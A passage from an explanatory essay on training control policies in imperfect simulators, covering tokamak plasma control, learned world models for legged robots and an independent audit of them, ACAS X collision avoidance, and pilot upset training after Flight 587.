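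The simulator calculated how the plasma's shape and total current respond to the coils, but not how heat and current spread within the plasma. During training, the researchers varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current distribution within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also added realistic delays, sensor noise and voltage errors.

This still left some plasma states that the simulator represented poorly. Degrave and colleagues kept the policy out of them with "learned-region avoidance". When a simulated plasma entered one of these states, the episode ended and the policy received a large negative reward. They enforced the machine's operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, in the same way. Some episodes therefore ended because the simulator could no longer predict the plasma reliably, whether or not the plasma was dangerous.

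The method could also deal with a known hardware fault without reproducing it in the simulator. TCV's power supply can get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. The researchers changed the reward to discourage currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply more voltage when reversing a current, so that the current passed through zero quickly.

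On the real tokamak, the policy worked without further training. In a first test lasting about a second, it kept the plasma current within about 0.5% of its target and the plasma's outline within 0.75 centimetres, on average. Other policies produced several unusual shapes, including two plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

Unlike SPiDR's penalty, this approach can handle an error that all the simulators share, but only if someone has noticed it. The policy also gets no training in what to do beyond the boundary, like a walking policy whose episodes end at a fall.

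Degrave and colleagues do not claim that their policies will always prevent disruptions, which are sudden collapses of the plasma that can damage the tokamak. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a separate protection system, such as a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown.

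## A learned simulator built from data without falls

Degrave and colleagues could keep their policy away from plasma states that the simulator represented poorly, because they had chosen its equations and knew what the equations left out. A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of a machine's past movements to predict its next state, so it has no such equations to inspect. Recordings of a real machine capture its delays and friction, but they rarely include disasters, because engineers mostly record machines that are working.

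### How the simulator and the policy learn

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, trained learned simulators for the four-legged robot ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. ANYmal D's state consists of 45 numbers: the body's speed, rotation and tilt, and the angle, speed and torque of each of the 12 joints. The network reads the last 32 states and joint commands, a little over half a second of movement, and predicts the next state. It then adds that prediction to its input and predicts the state after it, and so on. Training compares $N = 8$ predictions in a row with the recording and minimises the average error

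$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[L_o(o'_{t+k}, o_{t+k}) + L_c(c'_{t+k}, c_{t+k})\right].$$

Here $o$ and $o'$ are the recorded and predicted states, $c$ and $c'$ are the recorded and predicted contacts with the ground, including falls, and $L_o$ and $L_c$ measure the differences.

To train a policy, the program starts 4,096 imagined robots from recorded states. The policy picks their joint commands, the network predicts the resulting states, and the program calculates the reward from those predictions. If the network predicts that a robot has fallen, that robot's episode ends. After 100 steps, or two seconds, an ordinary reinforcement learning method updates the policy.

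Li and colleagues first trained the network on 6 million steps from a physics simulator. They ended each run when the robot's body touched the ground, and taught the network to predict those endings. The finished policy walked on the real ANYmal D without further training. It followed speed commands as well as a policy trained directly in the physics simulator, with an average reward of 0.90 for both. The researchers also describe the robots keeping their balance after unexpected impacts, but do not report how often the robots fell.

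The network also kept learning while the policy trained, using data from a single robot in the physics simulator. Early on, the policy exploited small errors in the network, so its imagined reward rose above its true one. This behaviour also made the simulated robot crash, and the crashes helped correct the network. The robot crashed more than 20 times on average, which is one reason the researchers did not try this training on a real robot.

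### Recordings in which danger ends safely

Recordings lack disasters partly because disasters are rare, and partly because the people and policies being recorded avoid them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes how this affects networks that predict video from a car's camera. Drivers resolve most conflicts before they become crashes, so a recording of a dangerous moment almost always ends safely, and a network trained on such recordings learns to predict safe endings. The researchers gave two existing networks dashcam footage from the last two seconds before real crashes, and both often predicted that no crash would happen.

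Robot recordings have the same gap. To collect data on a real ANYmal D, Li and colleagues used a policy that already walked well, confined the robot to a rectangle, and sent it back towards the middle when it could not find a safe direction. In about an hour of walking, the robot never fell or hit anything. These precautions make sense for an expensive robot, but a network trained on the data sees no examples of falls.

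### The ANYmal D audit

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026), an independent researcher, rebuilt the ANYmal D simulator and tested policies trained in it, working mostly on a 2017 laptop. Singh started from the code, one trained network and one recording that Li and colleagues had released. Before training anything, Singh confirmed that the rebuilt network gave exactly the same outputs, errors and updates as the original code.

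The recording has 10,000 rows and lasts 200 seconds. The robot trots on flat ground, following about 20 different speed and turning commands, and never falls. The recording comes from a simulation, since every joint speed is exactly zero at the start of each of its ten episodes, which would not happen on a real robot. Singh mainly trained on eight episodes, or about 8,000 steps, 0.13% of the number Li and colleagues used.

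The rebuilt networks did reasonably well at predicting recorded movements they had not trained on. Singh also measured how a small error in a network's own state changed over two seconds. The error shrank to less than half its original size in networks trained on eight of their own predictions in a row, and more than tripled in networks trained to predict a single step.

To test policies, Singh built a model of ANYmal D by hand in MuJoCo, a physics engine. The audit's results "in physics" come from this second simulator, and no part of the audit used a real robot. Singh tuned the model to match the recording, then checked it by running the original paper's walking policy, which fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

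Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model, though they fell in at most one of 512 imagined episodes. Their imagined rewards were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the released network, which fell in 10% of episodes in the physics model. Anyone choosing a policy by its imagined reward would therefore have picked one that always fell. The rewards are not strictly comparable, however, because the released network deducts a penalty for uncertainty that the three rebuilt simulators lacked.

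### How a policy exploits the missing falls

A fall predictor that always outputs "no fall" makes no mistakes on a recording without falls, so training doesn't push it toward any other output. Episode termination then can't discourage falling, because no imagined episode ends. The reward also deducts points for tilting, but the program calculates the tilt from predicted states, which may be wrong for a robot that is toppling over because the recording contains no falls to learn from.

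Training steers the policy toward such errors. Suppose the policy could choose among 1,000 equally bad gaits, and the network misjudges each by a random amount, typically one point, too high as often as too low. The gait that looks best will look about three points better than it is. A network that is right on average can therefore still lead the policy to a bad gait, because training favors whatever the network overrates most. More training can worsen the problem by making the search more thorough.

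Singh's measurements fit this account. The failed policies' imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the original policy's, while those of the policy trained in the released network lay 1.9 times as far. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true movements leading up to falls in the physics model, they predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases.

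But the released network also predicted none of the eight falls of its own policy in this test, and that policy could walk. Failing to predict falls therefore cannot be the only reason the rebuilt simulators produced policies that always fell. The recording was also short and covered a narrow range of movement. Only 12.8% of the speed and turning commands used to train the policies were close to one in the recording, so the policies had to go beyond the recorded data to follow most commands.

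### Penalising uncertainty

If the danger lies outside the recording, an obvious remedy is to discourage the policy from going there. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, gave the network five separate outputs that each predict the next state. Where the recording offers little guidance, the five tend to disagree, and the program subtracts the disagreement $u$ from the reward $r$:

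$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda u.$$

SPiDR's penalty works on the same principle but compares randomized physics simulators. The choice of $\lambda$ also matters a great deal with the learned simulator. Policies walked with $\lambda$ at 1.0. At 0.5 or less, they exploited the network's errors and then collided or failed to walk when tested outside it. At 2.0 or more, they mostly stood still.

Li and colleagues also report a policy that walked on the real ANYmal D after learning from the hour of real recordings without falls. This is the best evidence that a learned simulator can work without data on disasters, because a policy that never strays from recorded walking does not need examples of falls. The policy learned from about 20 times as much data as Singh's rebuilt networks, and the commands in that data were drawn at random. Li and colleagues show the result in a video but do not report the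 number of trials or falls, and they write that the penalty alone is "insufficient for fully stable policy learning". They recommend adding data from a physics simulator, partly because the real recordings do not show when the robot touches the ground.

When Singh rebuilt the network with five outputs and used the penalty, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. In imagined episodes, this simulator always predicted a fall by about step 17, a third of a second in. The rebuilt simulators without the penalty had almost never predicted falls. A network trained on data without falls can apparently predict them too often or too rarely.

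A policy can learn from the penalty that a prediction is doubtful, but not whether the robot would fall or how to save it. The penalty's size is also unreliable. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compared the disagreement with the released network's true errors. Disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps (1 is a perfect ordering). But only 4.6% of the errors were as small as the disagreement implied, when about 68% should have been.

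In the released network, the disagreement is too small by a factor that grows from 6.6 after one step to 31 after 100, so no single $\lambda$ can correct it throughout an imagined run. One cause is that the five outputs share most of the network. Another is that the program averages their predictions at each step and feeds all five the same average, so differences between them don't build up from step to step.

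The penalty can even reward falling. Suppose walking earns 1 point per step and $\lambda$ is 1. The policy still gains half a point per step when the disagreement is 0.5, but it loses half a point per step when the disagreement is 1.5, so the best policy is then to end the episode as soon as possible. Something like this happened in another of Singh's simulators, where the disagreement was much larger than in the released network. The policy learned to end imagined episodes immediately, and their length fell from 228 steps to 1.

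### More data and better predictions

That simulator was trained on far more data, 6 million steps that Singh generated in the physics model. About a quarter of the steps came from earlier test policies, some of which fell in more than half of their episodes, and another fifth came from heavy noise or random movement. The data must therefore have included many falls, but the policy trained in the simulator still did not walk.

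Singh later found two mistakes in the training, so this result does not show that falls are useless as training data. The training gave too little weight to errors in quantities such as body tilt, and it stopped after about a tenth of one pass through the data. In the last experiment, Singh instead took the released network, which has neither problem, and trained it a little further on data from the physics model.

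| Simulator | Training data | Its policies in the physics model |
|---|---|---|
| Released network | Not recorded, probably millions of steps | Walked, but fell in 37% of episodes in the main test |
| Three rebuilt networks, no penalty | About 8,000 steps without falls | Fell in every episode |
| Rebuilt network with penalty | The same recording | One stood still, one fell in every episode |
| New network with penalty | 6 million steps, including falls | Did not walk |
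| 18 further-trained copies of the released network | Extra data from the physics model | Walked in 5 of the 18 cases |

All 18 copies predicted the physics model's movements better than the released network did, both one and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them no longer produced policies that walked, in some cases after only 20 small updates. This suggests that fine-tuning a learned simulator on data from the real robot, a standard remedy for the reality gap, could make the simulator's predictions more accurate but the policies it produces worse.

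Prediction error on recorded movements is a poor test of a simulator because a policy in training also makes other movements. A second test ran the original paper's policy inside each simulator and measured how well it followed its commands. This ranked the 19 simulators much more accurately by how well the policies trained in them walked. But it requires a policy that already works, and since all 19 simulators were derived from the released network, the test may only measure how far each had changed from it.

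The audit does not prove that the missing falls caused the failures. Singh never trained two simulators that differed only in whether the recording included falls, so the short recording, the narrow range of commands and the absence of a penalty could also explain the failures. The policies had only 500 rounds of training, compared with 2,500 in the original work. They walked on flat ground in a homemade physics model, and no one has independently reproduced the results. The audit does show that a simulator can predict walking well and almost never predict a fall while every policy trained in it falls, but it does not show how often that would happen with a well-made simulator and a real robot.

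### Adding variety and failures

Domain randomization normally varies settings such as friction, but a learned simulator has no such settings. In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) instead switch off a random selection of the simulator network's internal units at every step, so the policy in effect trains across a huge number of slightly different simulators. The policy then has less to gain from exploiting an error that only some versions make. The network must also be trained with units switched off, or switching them off later would make its predictions useless.

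Policies trained this way did better than earlier ones when moved from the learned simulator to the original environment. The original environments were two video games, one about driving and one about dodging attacks, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to robots. All versions of the network learn from the same recordings. If these contain no falls, switching units off may change the network's predictions about falling but adds no information about what a fall is like.

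Other researchers therefore add failures to the data. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of a robot arm succeeding at a task and altered the movements, for example by opening the gripper too early. They ran each altered movement in a simulator or on a real arm to see whether it failed, then trained existing networks on the failures and the altered movements that still succeeded. On 484 failing movements in simulation, the share that the network rated as likely successes fell from 80% to 38% (the average of four training runs). On a real arm, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%.

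Part of such an improvement can come from the network simply predicting failure more often. In the training run that the researchers examined most closely, the share of successful movements that the network wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, it predicted failure for almost all of the failures, but also for 99% of the successes. A walking policy trained with a network like that might well learn not to move. Better predictions also didn't make the arm more successful. It completed about 97% of its simulated tasks with or without the added failures.

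The kind of failure also matters. For the same number of failures, the altered movements helped the network separate success from failure far better than ordinary failed attempts did. An altered movement starts from the same situation as a successful one, so the network can learn which action made the difference. For a walking robot, this suggests pairing each recorded fall with a nearly identical stumble from which the robot recovered, though no one has tested this on the ANYmal D simulator. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), which trains policies directly from recordings, supports the general point. Mixing collisions with successful runs without distinguishing them gave the worst results of all the methods tested, while a method that treated the two differently reduced collisions.

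Some learned simulators can predict failures without this help. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes one that produced realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target, after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations only. These failures differ only slightly from success, and the network had already learned from other data before fine-tuning. A fall takes a robot much further from anything in a recording of normal walking.

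Most of the added failures come from physics simulators. *WorldGuide* (2026) takes them from disturbed movements and half-trained policies, and *ProWorld* (2026) also collects failed attempts in simulation. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) provides 62,000 simulated robot runs and 300 real failures for testing. Its method improved predicted video of the real failures by 0.68 decibels, which is roughly 14% less squared error. This modest gain shows that simulated failures can teach a network something about real ones. But using them also brings back the reality gap that learning from real recordings was meant to avoid, since the network would then learn about falls from a physics simulator.

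## Aircraft collision avoidance optimised on simulated encounters

Recordings of air traffic contain almost no collisions, but engineers used them to develop ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), a warning system that US and European regulators now permit on airliners. A computer calculated the system's advice in advance by optimising it against a model of encounters between two aircraft, with a large penalty for near-collisions.

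ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large airliners have carried since the 1990s. Both are a last protection against collision when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed. They track nearby aircraft mainly through transponders, radio units that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. A traffic alert warns the crew that another aircraft is close. A resolution advisory gives the crew a manoeuvre to avoid it, such as descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

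### The rules that ACAS X replaces

TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines, and if the aircraft would soon pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second delay for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest advisory in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

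The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 if both carry it and their pilots follow the advisories. Some of its authors work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped design both TCAS and ACAS X.

TCAS's rules work less well when an aircraft departs from its expected path. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instructions to descend and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by changing the second crew's advisory from descend to climb. Engineers later added a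 rule for that situation, but changing one rule can have unexpected effects on others.

TCAS also raises many unnecessary alarms. In more than four years of US monitoring, 51% of its advisories came when two aircraft were passing in visual conditions with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet.

### States, actions and costs

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, describes an encounter with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Because the advisories change only the vertical path, $\tau$ alone can represent the horizontal movement. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which means the crew don't need to do anything.

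The model is probabilistic. The other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, usually gently, and the pilot's reaction time varies.

The designers set a large catastrophe penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision below one in ten. The designers also set small penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Without these small penalties, the safest policy would be to alert whenever there was any chance of danger, and pilots would stop trusting the system.

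Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, demonstrated the idea with a simpler cost for each encounter,

$$c = C + \lambda A,$$

where $C$ is 1 if a near-collision occurs, $A$ is 1 if the system alerts, and both are otherwise 0. The number $\lambda$ is the cost of an alert as a fraction of the cost of a near-collision.

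### Computing the table backwards

The optimisation method is dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter and works back. The program first divides the variables into a grid. In the 2010 demonstration, the grid had steps of 100 feet, 250 feet per minute and one second, which gave 2.14 million states. At $\tau = 0$ the program knows whether each state is a near-collision. For a state $s$ one second earlier, it calculates the expected cost of every action $a$ from the costs of the states $s'$ that may follow, and keeps the lowest:

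$$J^*(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J^*(s') \right].$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ in the next second. The program then moves back another second and repeats the calculation. The result is a table of the expected cost of every action in every state. In 2012 the calculation for ACAS X took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and the table filled about 300 megabytes.

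In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state once a second. Its sensors are imprecise, so the estimate is a set of possible states, each with a probability. The system averages the table's costs over those states, weighted by probability, and gives the advice with the lowest average.

Dynamic programming, unlike reinforcement learning, needs no trial and error because the model already supplies the probabilities. A drone learning by trial may never encounter the rare gust that makes cutting a corner dangerous. Dynamic programming would multiply the gust's million-point penalty by its probability of 1 in 100,000 and count 10 points against the shortcut from the start.

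The method needs explicit probabilities and very few variables. For example, the state of the walking robot ANYmal D consists of 45 numbers, so a grid with only ten values for each would have $10^{45}$ entries. Deep reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but Katz and colleagues say it is often brittle in this application. A finished table also suits certification because regulators can examine a fixed version and manufacturers only have to program the lookup.

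Some of the optimised advice surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. If the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, it can be best to wait until it is clear which aircraft will be higher, because an early alert might send the crew the wrong way and need reversing.

### How the cost of an alert changes its timing

In an example with invented numbers, another aircraft is on course for a near-collision in 30 seconds, and the system can alert once, 30, 20 or 10 seconds beforehand. In 70% of cases, the other aircraft moves out of the way before the 20-second mark. Half of the remaining aircraft do so before the 10-second mark, and 80% of those still on course at that point cause a near-collision if nobody acts. The chance of a near-collision after an alert is 0.1% if the system alerts at 30 seconds, 1% at 20 seconds and 20% at 10 seconds.

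Let an alert cost 1 and a near-collision cost 100, so that $\lambda$ is 0.01. Working backwards:

1. At 10 seconds, an alert costs $1 + 0.2 \times 100 = 21$ and silence costs $0.8 \times 100 = 80$. Alerting is better.
2. At 20 seconds, an alert costs $1 + 0.01 \times 100 = 2$. Waiting costs $0.5 \times 21 = 10.5$, because half of these aircraft will move away. Alerting is better again.
3. At 30 seconds, an alert costs $1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 1.1$. Waiting costs only $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, so the system waits.

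The crew therefore hears the warning at 20 seconds, if the other aircraft is still on course. Changing the cost of a near-collision moves the warning:

| Cost of a near-collision, in alerts | Time of warning | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 seconds before | 15% | 3% |
| 100 | 20 seconds before | 30% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 30 seconds before | 100% | 0.1% |

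Without a collision avoidance system, 12% of these encounters would end in a near-collision. Raising the penalty for a near-collision from 100 to 1,000 removes two thirds of the remaining near-collisions but more than triples the alerts.

In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues varied $\lambda$, which sets the penalty for an alert relative to a collision, and simulated 10,000 encounters at each setting. When the penalty was low, up to 99% of encounters ended without a near-collision, but the system alerted far too often. When it was high, the system rarely alerted, and only about 80% of encounters ended without a near-collision, the same as with no system. They suggest choosing $\lambda$ by the level of safety it produces, because people find it hard to say how many false alarms would be as bad as one collision.

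A proof also shows that no other policy could have fewer near-collisions at the same alert rate, but it holds only if the grid is fine enough and real aircraft behave like the modelled ones.

### Encounters built from radar tracks

The random accelerations used to compute the table are a crude description of air traffic. Engineers need encounters that resemble real ones and occur in realistic proportions to tune the costs and test the results. Lincoln Laboratory built a model of such encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

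The researchers extracted the encounters from the tracks and fitted two Bayesian networks, which are statistical models of how quantities depend on one another. The first samples a starting situation and preserves relationships such as higher aircraft tending to fly faster. The second samples the changes from one moment to the next. For aircraft in contact with air traffic control, the model generates both paths together, because a controller's instructions to one crew often depend on what the other is doing.

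Near-collisions are rare even in a realistic model. If they happen in one encounter in a billion, a plain random sample has to contain billions of encounters to measure the risk. Engineers therefore use importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often and gives each one less weight. If a dangerous type appears 1,000 times too often, each example counts for a thousandth. The weighting corrects the same kind of distortion that would make a drone too cautious if it trained with too many gusts.

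The developers also replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted, and simulated particular procedures with pilot and controller errors added. For stress tests, they took pairs of tracks recorded before TCAS existed and made them more extreme. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to steer simulated encounters towards the most likely near-collisions, so that engineers can see where ACAS X is weak.

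### Why a near-collision is easier to simulate than a fall

The shortage of near-collisions in the radar data matters much less than the shortage of falls in robot recordings. Two aircraft about to collide fly just as they would if they were far apart, so engineers can place ordinary flight paths close together and calculate the separation with simple geometry. A falling robot, however, moves in ways it doesn't during normal walking, and it hits the ground with parts of its body that normally never touch it.

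Simulation for ACAS X also needs little aerodynamic modelling, because the system only specifies a vertical speed, which the crew and the aircraft's own controls then carry out. The 2010 demonstration modelled their response as a five-second delay followed by an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. Sadeghi and Levine's drone benefited from a similar arrangement. The simulation can also omit what the aircraft do after a collision, because the task is to avoid collisions, not recover from them.

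Human behaviour is the hard part to model, because an encounter involves two crews and often a controller. But the model only has to predict how they affect a flight path for less than a minute, and radar has recorded many examples of this.

### Simulated results against TCAS

In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared an early version of ACAS X with TCAS on the same simulated encounters. They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, so the remaining risk was about 46% lower with ACAS X. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall, and 56% fewer when aircraft passed with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet.

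The optimised system did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, or over a third more. The developers had not included these approaches in the model used to optimise it. The failure was only a nuisance, and the developers found it because they tested that procedure separately.

The comparison probably overstates ACAS X's advantage somewhat. The developers had adjusted the system over six rounds of testing on the same kinds of encounters, so part of the gain may come from fitting the system to those tests. Katz and colleagues note that other organisations often evaluate a new collision avoidance system independently before the standards committees approve it, which gives some protection against this.

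### Flight tests, standards and service

During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The aircraft always stayed safely separated, so the flights could not measure how often ACAS X would prevent a collision. The team used the flight data to check whether the simulations matched real flights, update the simulation tools and find performance problems. Pilots later flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, in an evaluation that showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes.

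*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) explains that flight tests cover too few situations to prove safety, so much of the proof has to come from simulation. Collisions are also too rare for service records to provide that proof quickly. Katz and colleagues put the present rate at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours for jet transports, which fly some 75 million hours a year. That is about one collision every nine years, so it could take many decades to show that a new system had halved the rate. Alert rates are much easier to check, because both systems broadcast a report of every resolution advisory.

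RTCA, the US body that writes standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Its current standard for ACAS Xa is DO-385A, and manufacturers follow a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order, TSO-C219, to build equipment that complies. US and European regulators have acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, but large airliners can still meet the rules with TCAS. Other versions are at earlier stages. The one for helicopters, ACAS Xr, was still under development in January 2026, and Reliable Robotics has flown scripted encounters using an ACAS X-based system for uncrewed aircraft, according to AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*.

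### Pilots, unfamiliar encounters and compressed tables

Early versions of the optimisation assumed that every pilot responded to an advisory in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer acknowledge that departures from this assumption can make the system less safe. If the model has a fixed five-second delay, for example, the table offers no advice in the last five seconds before a collision, when a fast pilot might still avoid the other aircraft. They therefore replaced the fixed response with a probabilistic one. ACAS X now allows for a wide range of delays.

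The real range of pilot responses may be wider. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an article written from the industry's side, mentions a study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly to advisories. The article does not name the study, so the figure should be treated with caution. A system that updates its advice every second can partly make up for a poor response, but no lookup table can prevent a collision if one crew keeps flying towards the other aircraft and the other crew cannot get out of the way.

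Encounters outside the model are harder to handle because the probabilities in the table do not cover them. Engineers have since built encounter models for small drones, air ambulances, gliders and balloons. New types of aircraft that have hardly flown provide too few tracks, so their models have to rely on expert judgement. Generating millions of encounters from such a model will not correct a wrong guess about how the aircraft fly.

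Compression can introduce another error. Some researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the ACAS X tables in less memory, but a network only approximates the stored costs. If climbing costs 0.050 and descending 0.052, errors of 0.002 in opposite directions would reverse their order. When the true costs are that close, one wrong choice does little harm, though switching back and forth could confuse a crew. A large error in a small region would be much more dangerous, and it might not show up in the network's average error.

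This problem helped start the field of neural network verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's output for every input in a given range. Katz and colleagues give the example of proving that the network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. Such a proof can rule out a compression error, but it cannot show that the original table was based on an accurate model of how real pilots behave.

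### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, blamed systemic failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

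The jet's TCAS worked as designed, giving no resolution advisory because it suppresses them at low altitude, and the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not by itself have changed this, because the altitude limits would also have blocked advisories from ACAS Xa's better table. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told an NTSB hearing that both systems would have given only a traffic alert under the current limits.

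Equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr looked more promising. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype gave the helicopter crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before the collision. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) reports that the prototype reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 50% without changing the jet's altitude limits. This benefit is substantial, but it comes from a simulation of an unfinished system, and considerable risk remains.

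AVweb also reports that investigators believed ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr could have significantly reduced the risk. For ACAS Xa, this fits Suchy's account only if the altitude limits are also lowered. According to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the US airline pilots' union ALPA, the NTSB recommended moving new and existing aircraft to ACAS X and also wanted lower altitude limits for ACAS Xa's alerts. The NTSB considered a House bill, the ALERT Act, inadequate because it would only require the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits were feasible. Lower limits would mean using ACAS X where traffic is dense and there is little room to descend, so the encounter models would have to represent those conditions well.

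## American Airlines Flight 587 and pilot training in simulators

Pilots who practise recovering from a steep roll or a stall need a simulator that stays accurate after the danger has begun, whereas ACAS X needs only a simple model of flight because its task is to keep aircraft apart. In the late 1990s, American Airlines pilots trained in a simulator that misrepresented the danger. US investigators later listed elements of that training among the factors behind the crash of Flight 587, which killed 265 people.

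American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, left New York's John F. Kennedy airport for Santo Domingo on the morning of 12 November 2001. Less than two minutes later, its tail fin broke off and the plane crashed in Belle Harbor, a residential area, killing all 260 people on board and 5 on the ground.

### Seven seconds of rudder inputs

The rudder is a hinged panel on the back of the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. Airline pilots use it mainly to line up with the runway in a crosswind and to fly straight after an engine fails. To roll the aircraft, they turn a control wheel that moves panels on the wings.

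According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), Flight 587 was following a Boeing 747, never closer than 4.3 nautical miles (8 kilometres), and hit its wake twice in 15 seconds. At the second encounter the aircraft was at about 2,300 feet and 240 knots, banked 23 degrees in a left turn. The wake would have rolled it only about 10 degrees further. The first officer, who was flying, turned the wheel hard to the right and pushed the right rudder pedal. He then pushed left, right, left and right again, using all the available rudder.

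A rudder rolls an aircraft indirectly. It turns the nose so that the aircraft moves slightly sideways through the air, and this sideways angle, called sideslip, makes the aircraft roll. Because this takes time, the aircraft can keep rolling one way after the pilot has pushed the opposite pedal. On Flight 587, sideslip reached about 5 degrees after the first input and 11 to 12 degrees after the last, when the deflected rudder and the sideslip were both pushing the fin in the same direction.

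The rules require a fin to survive 1.5 times its limit load, the largest load engineers expect in service. The load on Flight 587's fin reached about twice the limit. In a certification test years earlier, Airbus had loaded a fin until it broke, also at about twice the limit, so the fin was stronger than the rules required. The NTSB found that if the first officer had stopped making control inputs at any point before the fin broke, the aircraft would have straightened itself.

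The board found that the probable cause was loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It also found that characteristics of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program (AAMP) contributed. The program taught pilots to recover from upsets, which the industry defines as unintended pitch of more than 25 degrees nose up or 10 degrees nose down, or bank of more than 45 degrees.

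### An exercise with the controls switched off

American started developing the course in 1996, after a review of ten years of accidents found that loss of control was the leading cause among large airliners. Pilots at that time generally had no training in upsets. One exercise in the simulator went as follows:

1. The instructor told the pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet, sometimes specifically a 747, and warned them about its wake.
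2. During the climb, the simulator produced some light turbulence.
3. The instructor pressed a button that rolled the aircraft about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way.
4. The simulator blocked the effect of the wheel and the rudder pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. The pilots did not know this.
5. Control returned over the next 1.3 seconds, but by then the aircraft was rolling so fast that it usually went to 90 degrees or beyond.
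6. The pilots rolled the aircraft level. Instructors told them to react quickly, and some told them to add a little rudder.

The block ensured that every pilot practised recovering from an extreme bank, but it also meant that pilots made large inputs and saw nothing happen. The NTSB reasoned that a pilot could learn to hold the controls at full deflection until they began to work, and could conclude that the wake was overpowering them. In a real A300 at 240 knots, the same inputs take effect immediately and violently.

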